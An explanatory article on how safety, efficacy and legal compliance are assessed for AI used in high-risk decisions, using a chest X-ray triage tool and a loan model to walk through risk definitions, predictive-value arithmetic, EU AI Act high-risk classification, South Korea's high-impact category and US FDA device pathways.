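# How safety, efficacy and legal compliance standards are set for AI in high-risk decisions

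## What do "safe", "effective" and "lawful" mean for an AI that helps to decide?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help people make decisions that can do serious damage when they go wrong, such as which patient a hospital scans first, who gets a loan, whom the police arrest, or when a car brakes. Someone has to show that such a system is fit for its use, usually before it is introduced and often again afterwards. The rules, standards, evidence and checks used to show this make up an assurance regime. Medicine, aviation and banking each have their own regimes, which also differ between countries, but versions of the same tests recur. Safety concerns whether the risk of harm is low enough. Efficacy, like the closely related term effectiveness, concerns whether the system produces the result people want from it. Legal compliance concerns duties that hold however well the system works, such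 as the duty not to discriminate or the duty to give reasons. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, similarly separates efficacy, compliance with rules, and open-ended risks that call for individual judgement.

Two invented systems, an X-ray tool and a loan model, illustrate these terms. The X-ray tool analyses every chest X-ray that family doctors request and moves those that look like lung cancer to the front of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist still reads them all. The loan model scores each applicant's chance of not repaying, and the bank refuses anyone whose score is above a cut-off. The company that develops either system is its provider, and the hospital or bank that uses it is the deployer. The provider states an intended purpose, meaning the use, users and conditions for which it made the system. This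 purpose matters because good results on adults' X-rays, for example, do not show that the tool works on children's.

### Safety

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a guide for people who write safety standards. The guide, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a particular context under society's current values. Setting that level is the hard part, and the guide leaves it to others. It lists considerations (what is achievable, what it costs, whether the product still suits its purpose) but gives no number. It also calls for reviewing the level when better technology becomes affordable. ISO/IEC are wary of the word "safe" because the public takes it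 to mean protected from every hazard, so they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

For the X-ray tool, the obvious hazard is that it fails to flag a cancer, and that X-ray then waits behind the ones it did flag. The hospital could cap how long any X-ray may wait. The risk that remains is the residual risk, and the risk acceptability criterion is the stated rule for deciding whether it is low enough. ISO/IEC rank protective measures in this order: a safer design, then guards, then information for the user. Information comes last because people may not follow instructions. An automatic cap on waiting time therefore ranks above an instruction in the manual reminding radiologists to check the back of the queue.

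The loan model fits this definition badly. ISO/IEC define harm as injury to health or damage to property or the environment, and a wrongly refused loan is none of these. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly ties safety to danger to life, health, property or the environment. Under such definitions a loan model is safe almost regardless of what it does, so applicants have to look to other law for protection.

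### Efficacy and effectiveness

A system has efficacy if it produces the intended result under test conditions, and effectiveness if it does so in ordinary use. *Tempering implementation optimism* (Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) expresses the two as the questions "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?" The answers can differ because trials often have selected participants, close supervision and well-funded sites, while ordinary staff have less time and uneven training. The terms are also used inconsistently. According to *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention*, Cochrane, an early source of the distinction, wrote "effectiveness" for what others call efficacy and "efficiency" for what they call effectiveness. US device law uses "effectiveness" as the name of a separate legal test.

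A test of the X-ray tool on stored images with known diagnoses would measure its efficacy. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial of the effectiveness of a similar, real system at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the AI moved suspicious X-rays up the reporting queue. The other days, when it did not, were the comparator (what researchers measure a system against). Across 93,326 X-rays, the median time to a radiology report fell from 47 hours to about 34 with prioritisation. The median time to a CT scan, the usual next step, was 53 days in both groups. Time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that reports probably did not arrive early enough to change what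 followed, perhaps because the hospitals had little capacity for immediate reporting and follow-up. Radiologists had the AI's output in both groups, so the trial tested only the effect of reordering the queue, not whether the AI helps radiologists to spot more cancers.

Whether that system "worked" depends on which result counts. The US regulation for this type of software, which FindLaw reproduces, requires test results showing "effective triage" and gives faster review of prioritised images as an example. The system's thirteen-hour gain looks good by that measure, but the system had no detectable effect on time to diagnosis.

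The loan model has a different gap between testing and use. A bank can test the model on past loans, but nobody knows which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Even a careful test on this data therefore covers only the people the bank chose to lend to.

### How one test can fail while another holds

Suppose the X-ray tool never flags anything. The radiologist reads the X-rays in the old order, so the tool is useless but leaves no patient worse off than before. It is harmless only because the radiologist still reads every X-ray. The US regulation describes software that does not remove cases from the reading queue and leaves the standard of care as the default. If a hospital stopped reading unflagged X-rays, the same tool would be dangerous.

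Now suppose that the law where the bank operates forbids lenders to use ethnic origin, but the loan model uses it because it makes the predictions slightly better, which reduces the bank's losses. Using the model is unlawful however accurate it is, because the duty does not depend on performance. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) includes a fairness principle of the same kind, that AI systems should not undermine legal rights or discriminate unfairly against individuals. Removing ethnic origin from the inputs may not solve the problem, because a postcode can carry much of the same information.

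A lawful tool can also injure. The hospital tells patients about the X-ray tool, protects their data and checks that it treats men and women alike. Then it buys new X-ray machines whose images differ from those on which the provider trained the tool, and the tool starts to miss four cancers in ten. Every duty of notice, privacy and equal treatment still holds while patients wait too long. (Medical device law makes safety itself a legal requirement, so in the wider sense such a device may become unlawful as well. That is a reason to keep "legal compliance" for the duties that do not turn on performance.)

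An injury alone does not prove that a tool is unsafe. Any tool that misses some cancers will delay someone's treatment if it is used on enough patients, and regulators may have accepted that risk in advance.

### Why "90 percent accurate" is not yet a standard

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test leaves alone. Give the X-ray tool 90 percent for both, and run it on 10,000 X-rays of which 1 percent, or 100, show cancer. It flags 90 of the 100 cancers and misses 10. It also flags 10 percent of the other 9,900, which makes 990 false alarms. Of 1,080 alarms, 90 are right: about 8 percent. This last figure is the positive predictive value, and it depends on prevalence, the share of people who have the condition:

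$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

The tool gives the correct answer for 9,000 of the 10,000 X-rays, so it is 90 percent accurate. A tool that never flags anything is useless, but it is correct for 9,900 of them, which makes it 99 percent accurate.

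If the loan model has the same sensitivity and specificity as the X-ray tool, and 10 percent of 10,000 applicants would default, it catches 900 defaulters and turns away 900 people who would have repaid. Half of its refusals are right, compared with 8 percent of the X-ray tool's alarms. The consequences of a false alarm also differ, because on an X-ray it brings forward a reading that was going to happen anyway, while at the bank it denies a loan to someone who would have repaid.

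The X-ray numbers are close to real ones. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a commercial system silently in Greater Manchester, with its output hidden from clinicians. The system can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and the hospital has to choose which of them should trigger priority. The team compared three choices on 13,802 X-rays:

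| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Share of X-rays flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.8% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 8.4% |
| 32 | 21.6% | 95.9% | 79.1% | 4.4% |
| 41 | 37.9% | 97.3% | 62.7% | 2.6% |

The software is the same in every row. A group of clinicians chose the 32 abnormalities after weighing missed cancers against workload, and no formula could have determined that choice. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

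Bramley and colleagues, some of whom work for the suppliers, assumed the 1 percent prevalence and did not follow up the 13,802 referrals. They measured sensitivity on a separate set of 1,282 patients with confirmed cancer, and included only those whose original report had noted an abnormality. The sensitivity figure therefore does not show how well the AI detects cancers that human readers miss. The team also used the same X-rays to choose the abnormalities and to test that choice, which tends to inflate the result.

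A usable standard would have to specify the measure, the population, the comparator and the minimum acceptable level. Some official texts specify some of these. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *Product Classification* mentions an AUC above 95 percent for software that prioritises images of lesions. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It summarises performance over all possible cut-offs, so a hospital cannot tell from the AUC how many cancers the tool will miss at the cut-off the hospital uses.

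### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish two kinds of check that people conflate in everyday speech. Verification establishes that the provider built the system to its specification, while validation establishes that the system meets the needs of a particular use. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on AI testing, adds that only validation requires knowledge of the user and the context.

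Suppose the hospital's contract requires the tool to put a priority mark on images from three makes of machine within one minute. An engineer can verify that with a stopwatch and a set of test images. To validate the tool, the hospital has to know who its patients are and what its radiologists do when a mark appears. A tool can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, a provider might build a model that predicts missed payments in the first year of a loan, exactly as ordered, which the bank then applies to ten-year loans. The model meets its specification but fails validation because it has a problem of validity, meaning that its score does not predict what the bank uses it to predict.

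AI makes both checks harder. NIST notes that some objectives cannot be turned into testable criteria, that many findings will only be probabilistic, and that results become outdated as the system or its surroundings change. Validation is particularly difficult because it requires understanding both the model and its eventual use, and the developer often doesn't understand the use, while the deployer often doesn't understand the model.

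### Process standards and outcome standards

An outcome standard sets the result a system must reach, such as flagging at least 95 percent of visible lung cancers in patients referred by family doctors. A process standard sets out how an organisation must build and manage the system, for example by keeping records, assessing risks, testing before release and investigating complaints. CDEI found that some established fields test performance directly, while others review processes.

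Outcome standards are appealing because patients care about results, such as missed cancers, more than paperwork. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* also requires members to base technical rules on performance rather than design wherever appropriate. But an outcome standard needs a measurable result and an agreed level, and in AI one or the other is often missing. For instance, the UK government's example of a bias audit includes the question "Is some bias acceptable?" under performance requirements. The two ISO/IEC documents it lists there are the same two it lists for methods of measuring bias, and a way to measure bias does not determine how much is acceptable.

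Much AI guidance therefore concerns process. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a recent example, NIST's draft evaluation framework of August 2026, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to develop their own assessments instead of a single test for everybody. A provider can follow every step of a process standard and still end up with a poor tool, but such standards can be applied to systems for which nobody has yet agreed on a numerical threshold.

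### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

A standards body is an organisation that develops and publishes agreed technical documents, usually through expert committees. ISO and IEC are worldwide federations of national bodies. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2012/1025* lists CEN, Cenelec and ETSI as the recognised organisations in Europe. None of them is a legislature, and the European Union's standardisation law (2024) defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory".

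Legislators and regulators can still give such a document legal weight, for example by incorporating it into law by reference. FDA did this in a rule issued in February 2024, which made ISO 13485:2016, an international standard on quality management for medical devices, part of the US requirements for manufacturers (FDA, *Medical Devices; Quality Management System Regulation; Technical Amendments*, 2025).

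The European Union's method is less strict, because providers can choose whether to follow the standard. The European Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard in support of a particular law, and the standard that the organisation adopts in response is called a harmonised standard. Once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to prove conformity in some other way.

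Either method carries over only the requirements in the document. ISO 13485 governs how a manufacturer runs its quality system. Incorporating it into law requires manufacturers to manage quality, but does not limit how many cancers an X-ray tool may miss.

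## How do regulators decide which uses of AI are high-risk?

Proving that a system is safe, effective and lawful takes time and money, so regulators reserve their strictest requirements for certain uses of AI. They can list these uses in advance, such as credit scoring or recruitment, or they can treat a system as high-risk if its output is a main basis for a decision that matters to someone. US rules for federal agencies rely on a test of the second kind.

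A list is easy to apply. The provider of a loan model can look up "creditworthiness" and know before writing any code whether the model is high-risk. But a list also includes harmless tools in the listed areas and omits dangerous uses its drafters didn't foresee. A test of influence can avoid both problems, but someone has to judge how far an output drives a decision, and that is usually the company that would have to meet the requirements if the system were classed as high-risk.

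The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI in force since August 2024, lists high-risk systems and then exempts some of them based on how much they influence decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, set out how the Commission interprets these rules. They were due by 2 February, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December. The EU also amended the Act in July, so parts of the draft describe outdated wording.

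### Products and their safety components

Article 6(1) deals with products covered by the existing EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as machinery, lifts, toys, gas appliances and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this article if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that the product meets its legal requirements. The X-ray tool is itself a medical device, and EU device law requires this assessment for most diagnostic software, so the tool would almost certainly be high-risk.

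A component can qualify as a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. The European Commission gives the example of AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only learns when a family likes the heating on is not a safety component, because the worst it can do is leave the home cold or raise the bill. The failure test is harder for providers to avoid, because they choose how to describe the purpose but have much less control over what a failure does.

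The July amendments narrowed this definition. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the old wording risked covering more systems than their risk justified. The definition of a safety component now explicitly excludes AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes. However, a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so the gas appliance should be classified as before. The change is probably smaller than it looks, since the Commission had already interpreted the old definition in much the same way in its draft.

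The AI Act's condition about outside assessment relies on judgements already made in product laws. For lifts, it relies on the view of the legislators who wrote the lift rules that lifts needed outside scrutiny, and makes no estimate of the danger itself. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside body if they follow harmonised standards. In the Commission's view, a manufacturer that takes this option still has a high-risk system, because the choice of procedure should not determine the risk class. Under the July amendments, a product does not meet the condition if it needs outside assessment only because it might cause radio interference, with no effect on health or safety.

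### Listed uses

The loan model is not this kind of product, and the Commission does not count purely financial loss as a danger that makes something a safety component. Article 6(2) covers the model instead, because it refers to Annex III, which lists evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals. The annex lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The Commission can add a use by formal amendment if it poses at least as much risk as those already listed.

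Some of the boundaries look odd. The European Commission considers a system that scores people for mortgages high-risk, but not one that scores them only for holiday loans or premium credit cards, because those services are not essential. Annex III covers life and health insurance but not car or home insurance. Software whose main purpose is to detect fraud is also excluded, even if a lender later uses its output in a credit score.

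Whether a use is classed as high-risk does not depend on how well the system works. A poorly built mortgage model and an excellent one are equally high-risk, which makes sense if the category is meant to determine who has to prove something. Having a human make the final decision does not take a use off the list either. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so it cannot also be a reason to exempt them from the category.

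### The exemption, and why profiling rules it out

Some systems work in a listed area but barely affect anyone. Article 6(3) lets a provider take such a system out of the high-risk category if it does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year applied for;
- improves the result of finished human work, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report;
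- detects departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

In each of these cases, the system does not materially influence the outcome. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly. For example, sorting visa documents into folders marked "identity documents" and "travel itinerary" is procedural, but labelling them as useful or less useful is a judgement about the case. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts that seem harmless on their own. If the parts together materially influence a decision, they count as one system, and the same applies to AI agents that pass work to each other.

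One of the Commission's examples is AI that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. The Commission considers it exempt because it only summarises and the official must still review the relevant information in the reports. This is not very convincing. Leaving a diagnosis out of the summary in effect labels it "less useful", and the official may not find it in the reports, since people use summaries to avoid reading everything.

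A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling, a term the Act takes from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or likely behaviour. This rule makes sense because the exemption is for systems that do not assess the merits of a case, and the decision usually depends on a prediction about the person.

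A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, even if the people it profiles are not the ones seeking a job or a loan. In another of the Commission's examples, a system compares a company's current hiring decisions with its past ones to find inconsistencies. This system could meet the condition about patterns of decisions, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and loses the exemption.

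The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database, though the July amendments reduced the information required for registration. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products already on sale, can ask for the reasoning, overrule the decision, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. An exemption spares the provider the duties attached to high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products.

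### South Korea's "high-impact" category

South Korea combines the list and the test of influence in a single definition. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, a system is "high-impact" if it is used in a listed area and may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, transport and student assessment. They also include judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening. Companies must review in advance whether their system qualifies, and they can ask the Minister of Science and ICT for confirmation.

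The loan model would probably be in the stricter category in both the EU and South Korea, but the two treat minor tools differently. In the EU, software that translates benefit applications is high-risk by default, and its provider has to find a condition that exempts it, record why the condition applies, and register the software. In South Korea the same software would probably never enter the category, because its effect on anyone is too small. This means less work for providers of harmless tools, but it makes classification depend heavily on how "significant" is interpreted. South Korea's minister can rule on doubtful cases, whereas the Commission's draft only refers unsure providers to a help desk and the market surveillance authorities.

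### How a provider could make a risk look small

The AI Act, like the ISO/IEC guide, defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that "probability", "severity" and "combination" can each mean several things, and that a provider free to choose among the meanings will choose the one that gives the lowest risk. The paper calls this "risk hacking".

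Probability depends on what counts as the event. Suppose that the loan model subjects one applicant in 10,000 to unlawful discrimination. For any single application the probability is 0.01 percent, which sounds negligible. If the cases are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in $n$ applications is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

which is 63 percent for 10,000 applications and more than 99.99 percent for 100,000. A provider can truthfully report any of these figures.

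It also depends on how the provider treats harms that it has never observed. A provider that estimates probability only by counting past cases will give such a harm a probability of zero, while one that starts from a prior estimate and updates it will not. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a provider that only counts cases benefits from collecting little data. The loan model is a severe case because the bank has no repayment data on refused applicants, so its records will contain no wrongful refusals, however many there were.

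The severity of a harm has no natural unit. Money works for some harms, and an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred. But in its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be expressed in monetary terms. If a mortgage is wrongly refused, the provider might measure the harm by the extra interest the applicant pays at the next bank, while the applicant might measure it by the loss of the house. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with rights, which avoids pricing them.

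The obvious way to combine the two is to multiply them and add up the results, which gives the expected risk:

$$\text{expected risk} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

Risk can be measured by multiplying the probability $P(E)$ of a harmful event $E$ by its severity $s(E)$. A one-in-a-million chance of a harm of size 1,000,000 then scores 1, while an even chance of a harm of size 10 scores 5. Many people would reject a ranking that puts a possible catastrophe below a likely nuisance. A regulator could instead consider severity first and estimate probability only for systems whose potential harm is serious enough. Starting with probability would select different systems, since rare catastrophes might be excluded before anyone considered their severity.

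Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies an approach that puts severity first and weighs the harm against the system's purpose and the costs of regulating it. They point to the Act's outright bans, such as the one on police use of live facial recognition in public places, which has some exceptions but does not depend on any estimate of how likely harm is. This reading is reasonable, though a legislature can ban something without having a theory of risk in mind. Their advice to require estimates under several interpretations doesn't depend on this reading.

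Risk hacking would probably not help the provider of the loan model much at the classification stage. The model uses personal data to predict whether an individual will repay, which is profiling, so it cannot qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), regardless of the risk figures. Even for systems that do not profile anyone, the Commission's draft leaves little room for arguments about probability, because it treats the four conditions as exhaustive and rules out any separate assessment of whether the risk is significant.

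Gasiola and colleagues read Article 6(3) more loosely, as an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk as actually used. If the Court of Justice agreed with them, providers would have more room to manipulate their risk estimates. On the Commission's reading, this problem arises mostly later, when the provider of a high-risk system has to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

The loan model's provider would have a better chance of avoiding the high-risk list by changing how it describes the model's purpose. It could sell the model as a tool for setting interest rates, since the Commission excludes pure pricing systems from the list unless they are integrated with a credit assessment. Yet offering an applicant a rate they cannot afford amounts to refusing the loan. The provider could also say that the model is only for holiday loans, but the Commission says it must be able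 to show the authorities that this is true. That rule is sensible, but it depends on the authorities having time to check.

It is hard to say how often systems will be misclassified. Gasiola and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not count cases, and counting them would be difficult before the duties apply.

### General-purpose models

Classifying an AI system's risk by its intended purpose is difficult when the system has no particular purpose. The same large language model can draft an email, summarise an X-ray report and rank loan applicants, and its developer may have intended none of these uses.

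Under the European Commission's draft, whether a system is high-risk depends on how the provider presents it. If the provider describes it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, and the system is high-risk. Taken literally, this would cover most general chat assistants, so their providers have a strong reason to write exclusions. The Commission will not accept an exclusion in the terms of service if the provider's marketing or examples promote the excluded use. This deals with blatant cases but does little when a provider sincerely forbids credit scoring and its customers use the system for it anyway.

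In that situation, Article 25 can turn the customer into the provider. This happens when a deployer or other third party does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that is already on the market, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

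A bank that sets up a general chat assistant to score mortgage applicants has changed the assistant's purpose, so it takes on a provider's legal duties for a system it did not build. Under the July amendments, the original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the bank could have to prove that a model is fit for use without being able to examine it. A separate rule requires suppliers and providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and access needed, but it is not obvious how that applies to a supplier that had forbidden the use. The risk of being in that position may deter banks from using general assistants this way, and that may be the intention. The Commission is preparing further guidelines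 on Article 25.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks, but it regulates the general-purpose models underneath them according to their capabilities rather than their intended purpose (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

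Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, define tiers for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A hypothetical tier is "can guide an untrained person through producing a known pathogen". The company then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Companies write these tiers themselves, so the worry about self-serving definitions applies here too.

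A common objection to capability tiers is that they are used as a proxy for risk but don't measure harm. A test showing that a model can plan a cyberattack doesn't show how likely someone is to use it for one or how much damage would follow. A model has the same capabilities whether anyone can download it or people can reach it only through a monitored service, but the downloadable version is much easier to misuse. The training threshold is even less closely related to harm, because it measures only how much computation went into the model.

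Supporters of tiers can reply that for some harms there is nothing better to measure. Gasiola and colleagues themselves note that events such as the use of AI to create a bioweapon are so rare, or so new, that nobody can estimate their frequency from data. A company can at least test capabilities before release. A low result is more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot help with a weapon adds little to that risk however many people use it. A high result shows only that a fuller assessment is necessary. The code allows for this by letting companies supplement their tiers with risk estimates and evidence about how a model tends to behave.

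This seems a good reply for rare catastrophes, provided that the tests reveal the model's full capabilities. It does not apply to everyday decisions about people. A model far too weak to help anyone build a weapon can still reject loan applicants because of their postcode.

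## What must a medical AI show to count as safe and effective?

US medical device law defines "safe" and "effective" in federal regulation 21 CFR 860.7, and the definitions are older than nearly all medical AI. FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies* explains them to manufacturers. A device is safe if its probable benefits to health outweigh any probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also demonstrate "the absence of unreasonable risk of illness or injury". A device is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people for whom the manufacturer intends it. FDA asks for reasonable assurance of both, rather than certainty.

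### Benefit is part of safety

Under this definition, a risk that is acceptable in a device that saves lives can make a device with very little benefit unsafe. If the X-ray tool that never flags anything also froze the image viewer now and then, the risk would be tiny, but the tool would fail the safety test because it has no benefit to outweigh that risk.

For a tool that does flag cancers, the comparison depends on how much each outcome matters. Suppose the tool analyses 10,000 X-rays and moves 90 of the 100 cancers forward, while the other 10 wait longer. Let $b$ be the average gain in health from an earlier reading and $h$ the average loss from a later one. Counting only the patients with cancer, the benefits outweigh the risks if

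$$90b > 10h, \quad \text{that is, if } h < 9b$$

If the hospital caps the extra wait at a day, $h$ is small and the tool passes easily. If unflagged X-rays wait for months, $h$ could be far more than nine times $b$. The regulation sets no values for $h$ or $b$, so FDA's reviewers have to judge them.

The definition of effectiveness is just as open, because it sets no percentage for a "significant portion" and no minimum for a "clinically significant" result. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the thirteen hours saved in the English X-ray trial are clinically significant.

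Both definitions depend on the use the manufacturer intends. FDA considers how reliable the device is, who will use it, and under what conditions, including those suggested in advertising.

### Valid scientific evidence

A manufacturer may submit any evidence, but FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence". The best kind is a well-controlled investigation. Partially controlled studies, studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories and reports of significant experience with a marketed device can also count, if qualified experts could fairly conclude from them that the device is safe and effective. Isolated case reports, unsubstantiated opinions and reports with too little detail to evaluate do not count. A careful record of the X-ray tool's results over two years might therefore count, but a letter from a hospital praising the tool would not.

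The rules are stricter for effectiveness than for safety. Evidence of safety can come from laboratory tests, animals or people, whichever is appropriate, but evidence of effectiveness must come principally from well-controlled investigations. The U.S. Code does let the government accept other valid scientific evidence of effectiveness if it is sufficient. Because the law relies mainly on controlled studies, "effectiveness" in US device law is often closer to what researchers call efficacy.

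A well-controlled investigation needs clear objectives, a method of selecting subjects that limits bias, and a comparison with a control. The control can be no treatment, a placebo, an established treatment or historical data on similar patients. For the X-ray tool, an obvious control is the usual reading order. FDA does not prescribe particular statistical methods, but the methods used must suit their purpose.

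One of these requirements, that the test device be "standardized in its composition or design and performance", is hard to apply to some AI systems. A manufacturer can meet it with an ordinary image classifier by freezing one version and testing that. But a generative system, which produces new text or images, may answer the same question differently each time, and another company may update its underlying model.

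### Three classes and three routes to market

These requirements apply only to software that is a medical device. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), AI is a device if it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, and FDA does not typically regulate AI for tasks such as scheduling or billing.

The law sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and record-keeping, because those give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness (the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 860* (2024) has the full definition). Class II devices also need special controls, requirements written for one type of device, such as performance tests. Class III devices usually need individual approval. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative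 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) labels the classes low, moderate and high risk.

Most class I devices need no review before sale. For the rest there are three main routes, which DataGuidance also matches to risk:

| Route | Which devices | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | Reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective |
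| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no earlier device to compare | That general controls, alone or with special controls, give that assurance |
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a comparable device already on the market | Substantial equivalence to the earlier device, called the predicate |

MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. The agency's public list includes each device's submission number, and the prefix shows the regulatory route: K for 510(k), DEN for De Novo and P for premarket approval (PMA). Well over nine in ten numbers begin with K and very few begin with P, so the full PMA test applies directly to hardly any medical AI.

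A new device is substantially equivalent to its predicate if it has the same intended use and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show with data that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A 510(k) file for the X-ray tool could compare its sensitivity, specificity and speed on stored images with an earlier tool's figures.

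A clearance therefore shows that a device is about as good as one already on sale, but not that patients do better with it than without it, unless somebody showed that for the predicate. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described the 510(k) process as focused on equivalence rather than safety. Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose the first tool finds 90 percent of cancers and FDA accepts a successor that finds 88 percent, because the difference is within the test's margin. If each new tool uses the previous one as its predicate and loses two points, the fifth successor finds 80 percent. A comparison with only the latest predicate would not reveal this decline, but FDA could stop it by also checking earlier devices in the chain.

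Defenders of the system reasonably reply that special controls apply to every device of a type, whatever its predicate, and that a chain of AI devices often begins with a De Novo decision in which FDA considered safety and effectiveness directly. The category for triage software began that way in 2018, with a product that flags suspected strokes on brain scans. But this protection depends on how strong the special controls are. A control that requires "effective triage" without setting a limit on how many cancers a tool may miss does not prevent a slow decline in performance from one device to the next. Finding out whether cleared devices do well in hospitals requires separate studies of their use.

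### Planned changes to a device

Normally, a manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This suits a scalpel better than software that could improve every month. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA authorise specified future changes along with the original device. It has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing and testing them, with acceptance criteria;
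- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The provider of the X-ray tool could plan to retrain it whenever a hospital buys a new make of X-ray machine. The protocol might require at least 500 images from the new machine, a sensitivity of at least 90 percent on them, and no loss of performance on the old machines. If the retrained tool passes, the provider can release it without asking FDA again; otherwise, the provider has to keep the old version or file a new submission. The plan couldn't extend the tool to children, because that would change its intended use.

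Covington notes that FDA authorised the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit power to do so and before it issued guidance. The statute that followed guards against the kind of decline described above by allowing a later device to use as its predicate only the version that FDA reviewed, not one that the manufacturer has since changed under a plan.

### Decision support that FDA leaves alone

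In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines. It must give recommendations to a health professional. That professional must be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

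FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted the third condition narrowly. Software could qualify if it offered a list of options, but generally not if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment. This gave developers who wanted to avoid regulation a reason to list worse treatments even when only one made sense. In January 2026, FDA revised the guidance to say that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software is still legally a device, so FDA could reverse this policy without a new law.

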